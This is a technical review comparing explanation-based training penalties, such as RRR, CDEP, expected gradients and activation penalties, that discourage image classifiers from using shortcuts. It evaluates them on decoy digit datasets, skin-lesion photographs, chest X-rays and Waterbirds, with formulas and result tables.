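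Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, report that models commonly learn a blend of rules when several fit the training data. They built a dataset with eight features where any of four rules, each using a different pair of features, gave the right training labels. A decision tree classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was only 54% to 77% on four test sets, each labeled using one of the rules. Logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks also learned mixtures of the rules.

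Their solution is to train several models together and add a penalty for each pair of models $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos^2(\nabla_x f_a, \nabla_x f_b) = \frac{(\nabla_x f_a\cdot\nabla_x f_b)^2}{\lVert\nabla_x f_a\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla_x f_b\rVert^2}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so a small step along one model's gradient changes that model's output and leaves the other's almost unchanged. Two models can meet this condition while both use every feature, so the method does not need to reserve separate features for each model. The method recovered the four rules in the eight-feature dataset.

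Images caused new problems because the models could satisfy the penalty without learning different rules. They could have very large gradients on pixels that never vary, or use alternate pixels of the same object. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore recommend first compressing images into a smaller set of learned features. A later paper, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), compared this kind of joint training with restarting ordinary training from different random weights. The restarts gave essentially identical models, whereas joint training gave models with clearly different boundaries.

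### How far the results generalize

The masked experiments show that the penalty can keep a small network from relying on a known shortcut when other evidence is good enough to replace it. Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST combine real data on flowers, tumours and digits with artificial shortcuts, although Ross and colleagues classed both as real-world datasets. Several features of the shortcuts' design make them easier to remove than the traces a hospital leaves in its chest X-rays.

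In Decoy MNIST, the square occupies 16 of the 784 pixels, in a corner where an MNIST picture is normally black. Masking it therefore removes almost nothing the network needs to read the digit. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied shortcut correction on isolated benchmarks. Their benchmark therefore includes photographic backgrounds and colour casts over the whole picture, as well as the usual corner patch.

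The masks were also exact, and Ross and colleagues did not test the penalty with masks that missed part of the shortcut or covered useful evidence. None of the three datasets required the model to give up information that only the shortcut contained, whereas a repaired pneumonia model would have to give up the information that asthma provides.

Network size may matter too. The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples, and in a highly nonlinear network the gradient can be very different a short distance away. Ghitu and colleagues argue that even small convolutional networks trained without regularization can have gradients that change drastically when the input changes imperceptibly. Convolutional networks were already the usual choice for images in 2017, but Ross and colleagues tested the masks only on fully connected networks with weight decay.

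## Which other explanations can be penalised during training, and how?

An input gradient can be close to zero for a feature that the model relies on, and penalising it requires second derivatives. Later researchers still penalised explanations in the training loss but chose other kinds of explanation, usually to avoid one of these problems.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the loss in a general form that covers most of these methods:

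$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big).$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss. In the second, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the explanation computed from the model, $\text{expl}_X$ is the explanation the annotator wants, and $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far apart they are. RRR uses the input gradient as the explanation, a target of zero for marked features, and the squared difference. Developers can change any of the three, as long as the explanation is differentiable with respect to the weights.

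### Averaging gradients along a path

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, chose an attribution that does not vanish when the model saturates. They started from integrated gradients, an older method that compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, such as a black image. It averages the derivative along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

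$$\text{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

At $x=2$, the saturated function $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a derivative of zero. On the line from 0 to 2, however, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. In general, integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that their sum over all the features equals the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$.

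The result depends on the reference. With a black reference image, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Erion and colleagues therefore average over references drawn from the training data $D$ and call the result expected gradients:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

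Writing the attribution as an average also makes it fast enough to use during training. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient computations per example, which is far too slow to repeat throughout training. Erion and colleagues draw as few as one reference and one value of $\alpha$ per example at each step, and rely on the many training steps to average out the noise. The references can be other examples from the same batch. A single draw per example adds one gradient computation per step, but training must still differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights, as in RRR.

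Expected gradients can miss a model's dependence on an input because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose $f(x)=x/2$ and the references 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. At $x=1$, the three contributions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the attribution is zero even though the output depends entirely on $x$. Sampling one reference at a time helps if the penalty squares each sampled value before averaging. The contributions 0.5 and −0.5 then no longer cancel, and the penalty reaches zero only when the derivative is zero along nearly all the sampled lines.

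Erion and colleagues mostly used the method with penalties that need no masks. For images, they penalized differences between the attributions $\phi$ of neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j}-\phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}|.$$

They first had to divide each map by its standard deviation, because training could otherwise have made this sum arbitrarily small by shrinking all the attributions, without changing any prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalty made the model more resistant to random noise but lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images from 93% to 85%.

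Another of their penalties encourages similar attributions for related genes in a model that predicts how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. It improved predictions for new patients. The same penalty applied to plain gradients gave no significant improvement, so the choice of attribution mattered in this task. A version with a randomized graph of gene relationships gave no significant improvement either. But none of these mask-free penalties identifies a shortcut. A model can rely on a hospital's metal token even when the attributions on it are perfectly smooth.

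### Splitting the output into two parts

Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition, and call the resulting penalty CDEP. The developer chooses a group of features, such as the pixels of a coloured patch beside a skin lesion. The method then splits the network's scores before the softmax, $g(x)$, into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is the contribution of the chosen group and $\gamma$ is everything else. At the input, $\beta$ contains the group's values and $\gamma$ the remaining ones, and both parts are carried forward through every layer. Multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ is easy to split because $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$, but a nonlinear step needs a rule for dividing its output. For a ReLU, one rule assigns $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ to the group and the remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$, to $\gamma$.

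Suppose the group contributes 3 to a ReLU unit's input and the other features contribute −4. The total is −1, so the unit's output and gradient are both 0. Under this rule, $\beta$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is −3, which add up to the output of 0. A penalty on $\beta$ can therefore reduce a contribution that does not appear in the gradient.

After converting the scores to probabilities, Rieger and colleagues penalize

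$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ runs over the groups chosen for example $i$ and $t_{i,S}$ is the target, which is zero for an irrelevant group.

Because the forward pass produces $\beta$, training with CDEP needs only ordinary backpropagation. This is most useful when a developer freezes the early layers of a pretrained network and trains the last few. CDEP then needs no derivatives for the frozen layers, whereas RRR must still backpropagate through all of them to reach the input. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP on skin-cancer images, training only the last layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier.

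Avoiding second derivatives does not always save time. On Decoy MNIST, with a small network trained from scratch, one pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with RRR, 17.1 with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients. CDEP used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues reported that expected gradients were too slow and needed too much memory for their skin-cancer experiment. Erion and colleagues replied that the reported differences in speed came from errors in the re-implementation of their method, and that training with expected gradients is faster than with CDEP in many cases.

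CDEP's main attraction is that it can penalize features individually without penalizing their combinations. Rieger and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in the training set and the test set inverts the colours. No mask can separate the colour from the digit, since both occupy the same pixels. They therefore penalized the contributions of single pixels, sampled from the places where digits usually appear. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so the network has to combine pixels to avoid the penalty. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is above the 10% expected from guessing but far below what a network that ignored colour would reach.

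In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained models on Decoy MNIST with masks that covered neither the digit nor the grey square. If CDEP worked only by correcting the marked evidence, these masks should have made no difference. But CDEP raised test accuracy by 17.8 percentage points with them, almost as much as the 18.2 points it gained with correct masks. Some of its benefit may therefore come from a general effect on training.

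### Activation maps

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of activation maps, grids of numbers that roughly preserve the layout of the image. Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method, combines the maps $A^k$ from one late layer into a heat map for class $c$:

$$G_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

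where $z_c$ is the score for the class and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. Each weight $w_k$ is the average effect of one map on the score. As Friedrich and colleagues describe it, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) put this heat map in the place of RRR's input gradient, multiplying it by the mask and penalizing the square. Training still needs second derivatives, but only through the layers after the chosen maps.

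Grad-CAM's heat map is coarse. In a typical ResNet, a 224×224 image has shrunk to a 7×7 map by the last convolutional layer, so each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels. A small token may share a cell with tissue that the model should use. The outer ReLU also discards evidence against the class. If a coloured patch makes a skin-cancer model less confident that a lesion is malignant, the heat map for "malignant" may not show the patch at all. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar omission in a Decoy MNIST example. The unpenalized model had clearly learned to use the grey square in the corner, but its Grad-CAM map did not highlight it, so a penalty on the map would have had nothing to reduce there.

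In 2024, Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, proposed penalizing the activations directly, without any gradient. They had trained networks with RRR on chest X-rays with artificial text tags and found that the tags could still reappear in the activations of deeper layers. For each chosen layer $l$, their method adds the activations of all channels into one map $A^l$. The loss is

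$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\rVert_1,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $D$ first widens the mask by one pixel in each direction and then shrinks it to the size of the layer's map. In deep networks they apply the penalty at a few points spread through the network, such as the output of each of ResNet-18's four blocks.

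The penalty can also lower input gradients, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for a negative input also has a slope of zero. Once training has turned off the units in the marked area, small changes to the pixels there no longer pass through them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a convolutional network with ReLUs, optimizing the activations in this way is enough to bring a pixel's gradient to zero, provided the penalty covers every unit that receives input from that pixel. In a deep layer, these units extend well beyond the tag. Zhang and colleagues widen the mask only slightly, because penalizing too large an area would interfere with learning. Units just outside the penalized area may therefore still respond to the tag.

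The activation penalty slows training only slightly. ResNet-18 processed 38.5 batches per second in ordinary training, 36.7 with the activation penalty and 12.5 with RRR. The activation penalty used the same 2.5 GB of memory as ordinary training.

Unlike an attribution, an activation shows only that the network has detected something, not that later layers use it. The penalty therefore suppresses harmless activations along with harmful ones. It also needs layers whose activation maps keep the layout of the image, and Zhang and colleagues leave other kinds of network to future work.

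### Directions in a hidden layer

A mask is little help when the shortcut is a colour cast over the whole photograph. A developer may still be able to label which images have the cast, and then look for a direction in a hidden layer that represents it. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations and let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the average activations of images without the cast to the average of those with it. A penalty on the model's sensitivity along this direction is

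$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \big(v\cdot\nabla_a f(a(x_n))\big)^2.$$

Dreyer and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2024. It resembles RRR, but it penalises the gradient along a direction $v$ in a hidden layer instead of the gradient at marked pixels. If $v=(0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient is $(4,-3)$, their dot product is $2.4-2.4=0$ and there is no penalty. The model can therefore use both hidden units, as long as a small step along $v$ leaves its output unchanged. Computing the penalty's gradient requires backpropagating from the output only as far as the chosen layer.

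Finding $v$ is the difficult part because images with and without the shortcut also differ in their labels. If most images with the cast show benign lesions, the average difference between the two groups includes the difference between benign and malignant lesions, and penalizing it would remove useful evidence. Comparing images within one class avoids this, but if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, no class contains images both with and without it. Like RRR, the penalty controls only the model's response to small steps.

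### The effect of a feature on training

All the attributions so far describe a model with fixed weights. An influence function estimates how the weights themselves would have differed if someone had slightly altered a training example and trained again. For the average loss over $N$ examples, the standard estimate is

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_n} = -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_n,\hat\theta),$$

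where $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shao and colleagues (2021) multiply influence functions by input gradients in their method RBR, short for "right for better reasons". The penalty then takes account of how a marked feature changes the model through training, as well as how it changes the output directly.

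RBR's explanation already contains second derivatives, so minimizing it requires even higher-order derivatives. In Zhang and colleagues' test, RBR reached 7.3 batches per second on ResNet-18, slower than RRR, and ran out of memory on the larger DenseNet-121. Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the loss to stop its gradients from exploding. RBR was also sensitive to bad masks. Its accuracy on Decoy MNIST fell by 22 percentage points with the misplaced masks that had helped CDEP.

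### Rewarding the relevant evidence

HINT ("human importance-aware network tuning"), introduced by Selvaraju and colleagues (2019), rewards relevant features, which Ross and colleagues had decided against. In the version that Friedrich and colleagues tested, the loss is the mean squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and a mask in which 1 marks the *relevant* pixels, the reverse of the convention elsewhere. The target of 1 is arbitrary because nothing about the task implies that value.

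Rewarding a model for using relevant features does not necessarily discourage it from using a shortcut. For example, a model with a weight of 1 on the relevant feature and 3 on the shortcut can raise the first weight to 3 without changing the second. Friedrich and colleagues tested HINT on pictures of clothing with the same grey squares as Decoy MNIST. Its accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without any explanation loss. HINT's loss also sets a target of zero for pixels outside the clothing, which should have discouraged use of the square, but the effect was evidently too weak.

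Penalties have the opposite weakness, because a model that gives up one shortcut may turn to another that nobody has marked. After Friedrich and colleagues used RRR against coloured patches in skin images, a heat map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph. HINT's heat maps highlighted the lesion more reliably. Rieger and colleagues noticed a similar problem with rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Their heat maps suggested that the network used rulers whether or not it was trained with CDEP, which penalised only the patches. These are impressions from heat maps, but they are consistent with how the penalties work, since a mask constrains only what it covers. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of feedback.

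The general loss allows any attribution target, and increasing the attribution to a sensitive feature is sometimes useful. Rieger and colleagues trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using records from COMPAS, an American risk-scoring system. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the standard model recommended prison for 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the model changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When they used CDEP to give race and its interactions more importance, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with about the same accuracy. Results varied by a few points between runs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

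### Keeping and removing regions

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use the model's response to edited images. They divide an image into 50 regions and look for small sets of regions that support the prediction. Each candidate set $S$ gets the score

$$F(S) = p(y\mid x_S) + 1 - p(y\mid x_{\setminus S}),$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only those regions visible, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with them blanked out, and $p(y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most, and so ranks the regions by importance.

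The annotator marks the relevant object, and the loss compares the ranked regions with this mask. If the top region lies mostly outside the object, the loss includes its score $F$. For each later region outside the object, the loss also includes any increase in the score from adding that region.

Suppose the top region in a picture of a boat is a piece of water. The model gives "boat" a probability of 0.7 when only the water is visible and 0.4 when the water is blanked out. The score is $0.7 + (1 - 0.4) = 1.3$. Training can lower it by making the model less confident in "boat" when only the water is visible, or more confident when the water is missing. Because this loss uses the model's output on edited images, it measures reliance more directly than any gradient penalty does. However, it depends on one way of removing a region, and a blanked-out patch may itself confuse the model.

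The search cannot be differentiated, so Chen and colleagues treat the chosen regions as fixed and train only on the scores. This avoids second derivatives, but the search is slow. A plain search for the best 10 of 50 regions would test 455 sets and run the model twice for each. Chen and colleagues stop the search early when they can, run it only at every tenth step, and skip examples that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. Even so, training took between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

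They tested three models (CLIP, ViT and ResNet-101) on two sets of photographs with object masks. Average accuracy rose in all six combinations, with gains ranging from 0.4 percentage points for ViT on ImageNet-S to 14.7 for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. RRR improved ResNet-101's accuracy on Saliency-Bench by nearly as much.

The masks alone might have explained the improvement, so Chen and colleagues also trained models that used the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds. Their method averaged 68.6% over the six combinations, compared with 67.6% and 67.4% for the two background methods, but it came first in only three of the six. Its advantage over editing the training images is therefore modest.

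They also tried the method on a model that operates a phone by tapping on screenshots. The share of correct taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, with one training run per method. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the gain three taps.

The attributions also overlapped more often with the marked objects, usually even when Chen and colleagues measured them with methods they had not used in training. The researchers state that this overlap does not establish "causal grounding, distribution-shift robustness, or deployment safety". The accuracy figures do not establish these properties either, because the photographs came from the original validation sets, where any shortcut in the training data may still work.

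### What each method requires

All the mask-based methods can handle a patch that moves from corner to corner, so the last column of the table covers shortcuts that have no region of their own, such as the colour of a digit or a tint over the whole image.

| Method | Signal | Annotation | Extra computation | Can it act on a shortcut with no region of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (RRR) | Sensitivity to each feature | Mask of irrelevant features | One gradient, differentiated again | No |
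| Expected gradients | Gradients averaged between examples | Mask, or none for smoothness and similar penalties | At least one gradient per step, differentiated again | Only with a custom penalty; one for colour failed on ColorMNIST |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | Part of the scores due to a feature group | Feature groups and targets | A forward pass that carries two parts | Partly, by penalizing single pixels |
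| Grad-CAM penalty | Weighted activation maps | Mask of irrelevant regions | Gradient back to one layer, differentiated again | No |
| Activation penalty | Activations in the marked area | Mask of irrelevant regions | Almost none | No |
| Influence functions (RBR) | Effect on the trained weights and the output | Mask of irrelevant features | Higher-order derivatives | No |
| Hidden-layer direction | Sensitivity along one direction | A label for whether the shortcut is present | Gradient back to one layer, differentiated again | Yes, if one direction captures it |
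| HINT | Grad-CAM map | Mask of relevant regions | Gradient back to one layer, differentiated again | No |
| Subset-based constraints | Output with regions kept or removed | Mask or box around the object | Up to hundreds of forward passes per example, at intervals | Only the part outside the object |

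## Which explanation penalty removes shortcuts best in direct comparisons?

No explanation penalty has performed best in every comparison. RRR did well with small networks when the shortcut was a grey square in the corner of the image, but badly in two studies with larger networks. CDEP performed best in its inventors' comparison but later failed a test that simpler penalties passed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies chose their settings and what they measured.

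### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Rieger and colleagues tested a naturally occurring shortcut in photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Their set has 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. Coloured patches, which they describe as band-aids, appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A network can therefore classify every image with a patch as benign without using the lesion.

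Rieger and colleagues made the masks with a program that divided each image into segments of similar colour and marked those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. They trained VGG16 networks and tested them on all the test images, then on only those without patches. The table gives averages over three runs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images classified as malignant that really are) and recall (the share of malignant images the network finds).

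| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but the second row suggests that there was little to gain from removing the shortcut. The network in that row never saw a patch in training, so it could not learn the shortcut, yet its AUC on images without patches was only 0.01 higher than the ordinary network's. CDEP's was 0.02 higher. Some of that gain may come from training on about twice as many benign images as the network that never saw patches, or from the general effect on training that CDEP also showed with misplaced masks.

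The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the dataset has no such images. A network that always answers "benign" when it detects a patch would therefore classify every patched test image correctly. It would do worse on the images without patches only if relying on patches had kept it from learning enough about lesions.

RRR's low score is probably due more to the training settings than to the penalty. RRR needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues limited it to 16 images per batch. They also used a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand times lower than their usual 0.01, because higher rates made the loss overflow. These constraints kept them from trying a wider range of settings. They concluded that penalizing gradients makes it harder for the network to learn relevant features. But they report no unpenalized network with the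 same batch size and learning rate, so we can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of slow training. RRR's AUC on all images fell to 0.86, but it should have stayed near 0.93 if RRR had merely failed to remove the shortcut.

On digits, the result depended on the kind of shortcut. These are test accuracies averaged over thirty runs:

| Dataset | No penalty | RRR | Expected gradients | CDEP |
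|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

RRR, CDEP and expected gradients all solved Decoy MNIST, with RRR slightly ahead. On ColorMNIST, where the digit's color is the shortcut, only CDEP did better than guessing. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. These results favor CDEP for shortcuts that occupy the same pixels as the real evidence.

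### Six methods under one protocol

Friedrich and colleagues compared five explanation penalties with a method that uses counterexamples, which are copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomized. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on Decoy MNIST and its clothing-image version, Decoy Fashion-MNIST, and VGG16 on the ISIC images from 2019. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs. The ISIC test set excludes images with patches.

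| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without decoy squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence functions (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

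All six methods bring accuracy on Decoy MNIST to between 96% and 99%, so it hardly separates them. On the clothing pictures, which are harder, RRR, RBR and counterexamples clearly beat the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP. Those two penalties seem to have done worse because they made it harder for the network to learn the clothing as well as to use the square. With them, the network classified only about 90% of its training images correctly, compared with 98.7% for RRR.

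No method improved accuracy on ISIC. This fits the small gap between the first two rows of Rieger and colleagues' table, because a correction cannot recover much accuracy if the shortcut barely reduced it. Accuracy is also a crude measure here. RBR's average of 80.3% is no better than calling every lesion benign, which would be right about 81% of the time if the test set has the proportions that Rieger and colleagues report.

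In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, RRR lost only 0.3 percentage points on ISIC. They used the same VGG16 architecture and batch size of 16 as Rieger and colleagues, but a learning rate of 0.001 and a different optimizer. The two results use different measures, so they are not directly comparable, but this is further evidence that the training settings caused RRR's AUC to fall to 0.75 in Rieger and colleagues' experiments.

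Friedrich and colleagues also tested the ISIC networks on a set where the benign images did have patches. The uncorrected network's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 93.0%, and the RRR network's from 88.1% to 94.2%. They interpret the higher scores as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent, but the lesions in patched images may also be easier to classify. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, the network trained without patched images also scored higher when the test included them (0.93, compared with 0.88).

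### Repairing a network that has already learned the shortcut

Developers often discover a shortcut only after training a model, and retraining a large one from scratch is expensive. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks on the two decoy datasets for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) without correction, then continued training with the correction on.

All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the test accuracy. With RRR, accuracy first dropped and then rose sharply. RBR reduced one network to random guessing.

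Friedrich and colleagues attribute RRR's temporary drop and RBR's failure to insufficient tuning. After 50 epochs the prediction loss is close to zero, so a penalty weight that suited an untrained network may be far too large. On Decoy MNIST they used weights of 10 for RRR, 100,000 for RBR and 1,000,000 for CDEP. They report that training became difficult when the prediction loss and the penalty differed greatly in size. This test therefore shows that CDEP and RBR are hard to apply to a trained network, though they might still work with a weight chosen for one.

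### Deeper networks and medical images

Zhang and colleagues tested whether RRR and RBR still work in deeper convolutional networks. They added text tags to 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" for normal images and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and similar tags to 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of osteoarthritis. They measured how much each network's score changed when they swapped the tags in the test images. Because the anatomy stays the same, this measures reliance on the tag directly, unlike the ISIC tests.

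On Decoy MNIST, RRR, RBR and the paper's own activation penalty did equally well. On the chest X-rays, RRR failed to stop DenseNet-121 from using the tag and RBR failed with VGG-16, while the activation penalty kept sensitivity to the tag low with all three architectures. On the knee X-rays, networks trained with the activation penalty showed little sensitivity to the tags, and those trained with RRR or RBR were much more sensitive.

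This is the best evidence that a ranking from a two-layer network may not hold for a deep one, but it does not settle how well RRR can do in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues tried RRR penalty weights only up to 1, while Friedrich and colleagues used 10 and 100 on their decoy datasets and Ross and colleagues usually used 1000. A larger weight might have helped, but weights are not directly comparable between datasets, so 1 was not necessarily too low.

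They may also have used a different penalty. The formula for RRR in their paper sums the network's outputs without taking logarithms. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to 1, so the gradient of the sum is zero. If they are the scores before the softmax, their changes can cancel. With two classes, a tag might raise the score for pneumonia by 3 and lower the score for normal by 3, which changes the prediction strongly but not the sum. The formula may only be shorthand for the original penalty. If the experiments followed it literally, RRR could have left such a shortcut unpenalized on the chest X-rays, unlike the 2017 version.

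### Photographs of everyday objects

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared losses, attribution methods and layers on two large collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. Each photograph may show several kinds of object, and the network must name them all. The annotations were bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the objects.

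Let $B_i$ be 1 for a pixel inside the box and 0 outside, the reverse of an RRR mask. Let $a_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$ with negative values set to zero, and let $\hat a_i$ be the same value divided by the largest one in the image. Rao and colleagues compared four losses:

- The Energy loss, which they proposed, is $-\sum_i B_i a_i / \sum_i a_i$. It rewards a high share of positive attribution inside the box.
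- The $L_1$ loss is the average of $|B_i - \hat a_i|$, which is lowest when the attribution fills the whole box evenly.
- A cross-entropy loss averages $-\log \hat a_i$ inside the box. It places no constraint on the pixels outside, so it puts no direct pressure on a shortcut in the background.
- RRR* adds up the squared attributions outside the box, after dividing them by the largest absolute value. It accepts any attribution method, so it is a relative of RRR and not the 2017 penalty itself.

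They scored the resulting explanations in two ways. The energy pointing game (EPG) score is the share of positive attribution inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a set of highlighted pixels, then divides the number of those pixels inside the box by the number of pixels that are highlighted, in the box, or both.

The Energy loss gave the best EPG for a given classification score, and the $L_1$ loss nearly always gave the best IoU. Both results follow closely from the definitions. Suppose a box has 100 pixels. A map with all its attribution on 10 of them has an EPG of 1 and an IoU of 0.1. A map spread evenly over the box and 50 pixels outside it scores 0.67 on both. The second map has the higher IoU, even though the first may highlight exactly the part of the object that identifies it.

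The attribution method mattered most at the input layer. B-cos networks, whose layers are designed so that each prediction can be written as a sum of pixel contributions, reached an EPG of 71.7% there with an F1 score of 79.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with gradients multiplied by the input reached 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0%. Rao and colleagues paired each attribution method with its own type of network, so the difference may come from the method or the network. At the last convolutional layer, all the networks improved. Penalizing a middle layer of the B-cos network improved the input-level maps about as much as penalizing the input, and trained 1.7 times as fast.

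Classification usually got slightly worse as the explanations moved into the boxes. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so background evidence was still useful. These experiments therefore can't show whether a penalty removed a shortcut.

Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds where every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. They tested only the Energy and $L_1$ losses, with bounding boxes for 1% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on the two combinations absent from training, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

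| Network | Penalized layer | Loss | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | None | 39.6% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Input | Energy | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Input | $L_1$ | 46.1% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Last | Energy | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Last | $L_1$ | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| B-cos | – | None | 37.2% | 43.4% |
| B-cos | Input | Energy | 40.4% | 56.1% |
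| B-cos | Input | $L_1$ | 37.0% | 51.1% |

Rao and colleagues treat waterbirds on land as the worst group and highlight the B-cos network's rise from 43.4% to 56.1% accuracy on it. But most of these networks, including all the B-cos ones, did worse on landbirds on water. The Energy loss raised accuracy on whichever group was lowest by only 3.2 percentage points in the B-cos network, compared with 16.5 points in the ordinary ResNet-50 penalized at the last layer.

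The network with the best explanation scores at the input layer therefore did not improve most against the shortcut. In the ordinary network, penalizing the input layer lowered accuracy on images of waterbirds on land, although results varied by several points between runs with the same settings.

### Choosing the penalty weight without unbiased data

The best penalty weight for removing a shortcut is hard to find without data in which the shortcut fails. For the decoy datasets, Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight using the test set, where the squares no longer matched the labels. They tried weights from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, so their accuracies are somewhat optimistic for every penalty. CDEP's chosen weight was the largest they tried, so CDEP might have done better with a larger one.

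Zhang and colleagues did not tune on the test set, but they chose the penalty weight using validation images with reassigned tags. A developer who can reassign tags knows exactly what the shortcut is and how to edit it, so they could do the same to the training images and might then not need a penalty.

Ordinary validation data can mislead a developer, as the chest X-rays show. The network trained without a penalty appeared to be the best with the original tags, but its score fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues swapped them. Similarly, on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected network had higher training accuracy than the RRR network (99.5% versus 98.7%) but much lower test accuracy (58.3% versus 89.4%).

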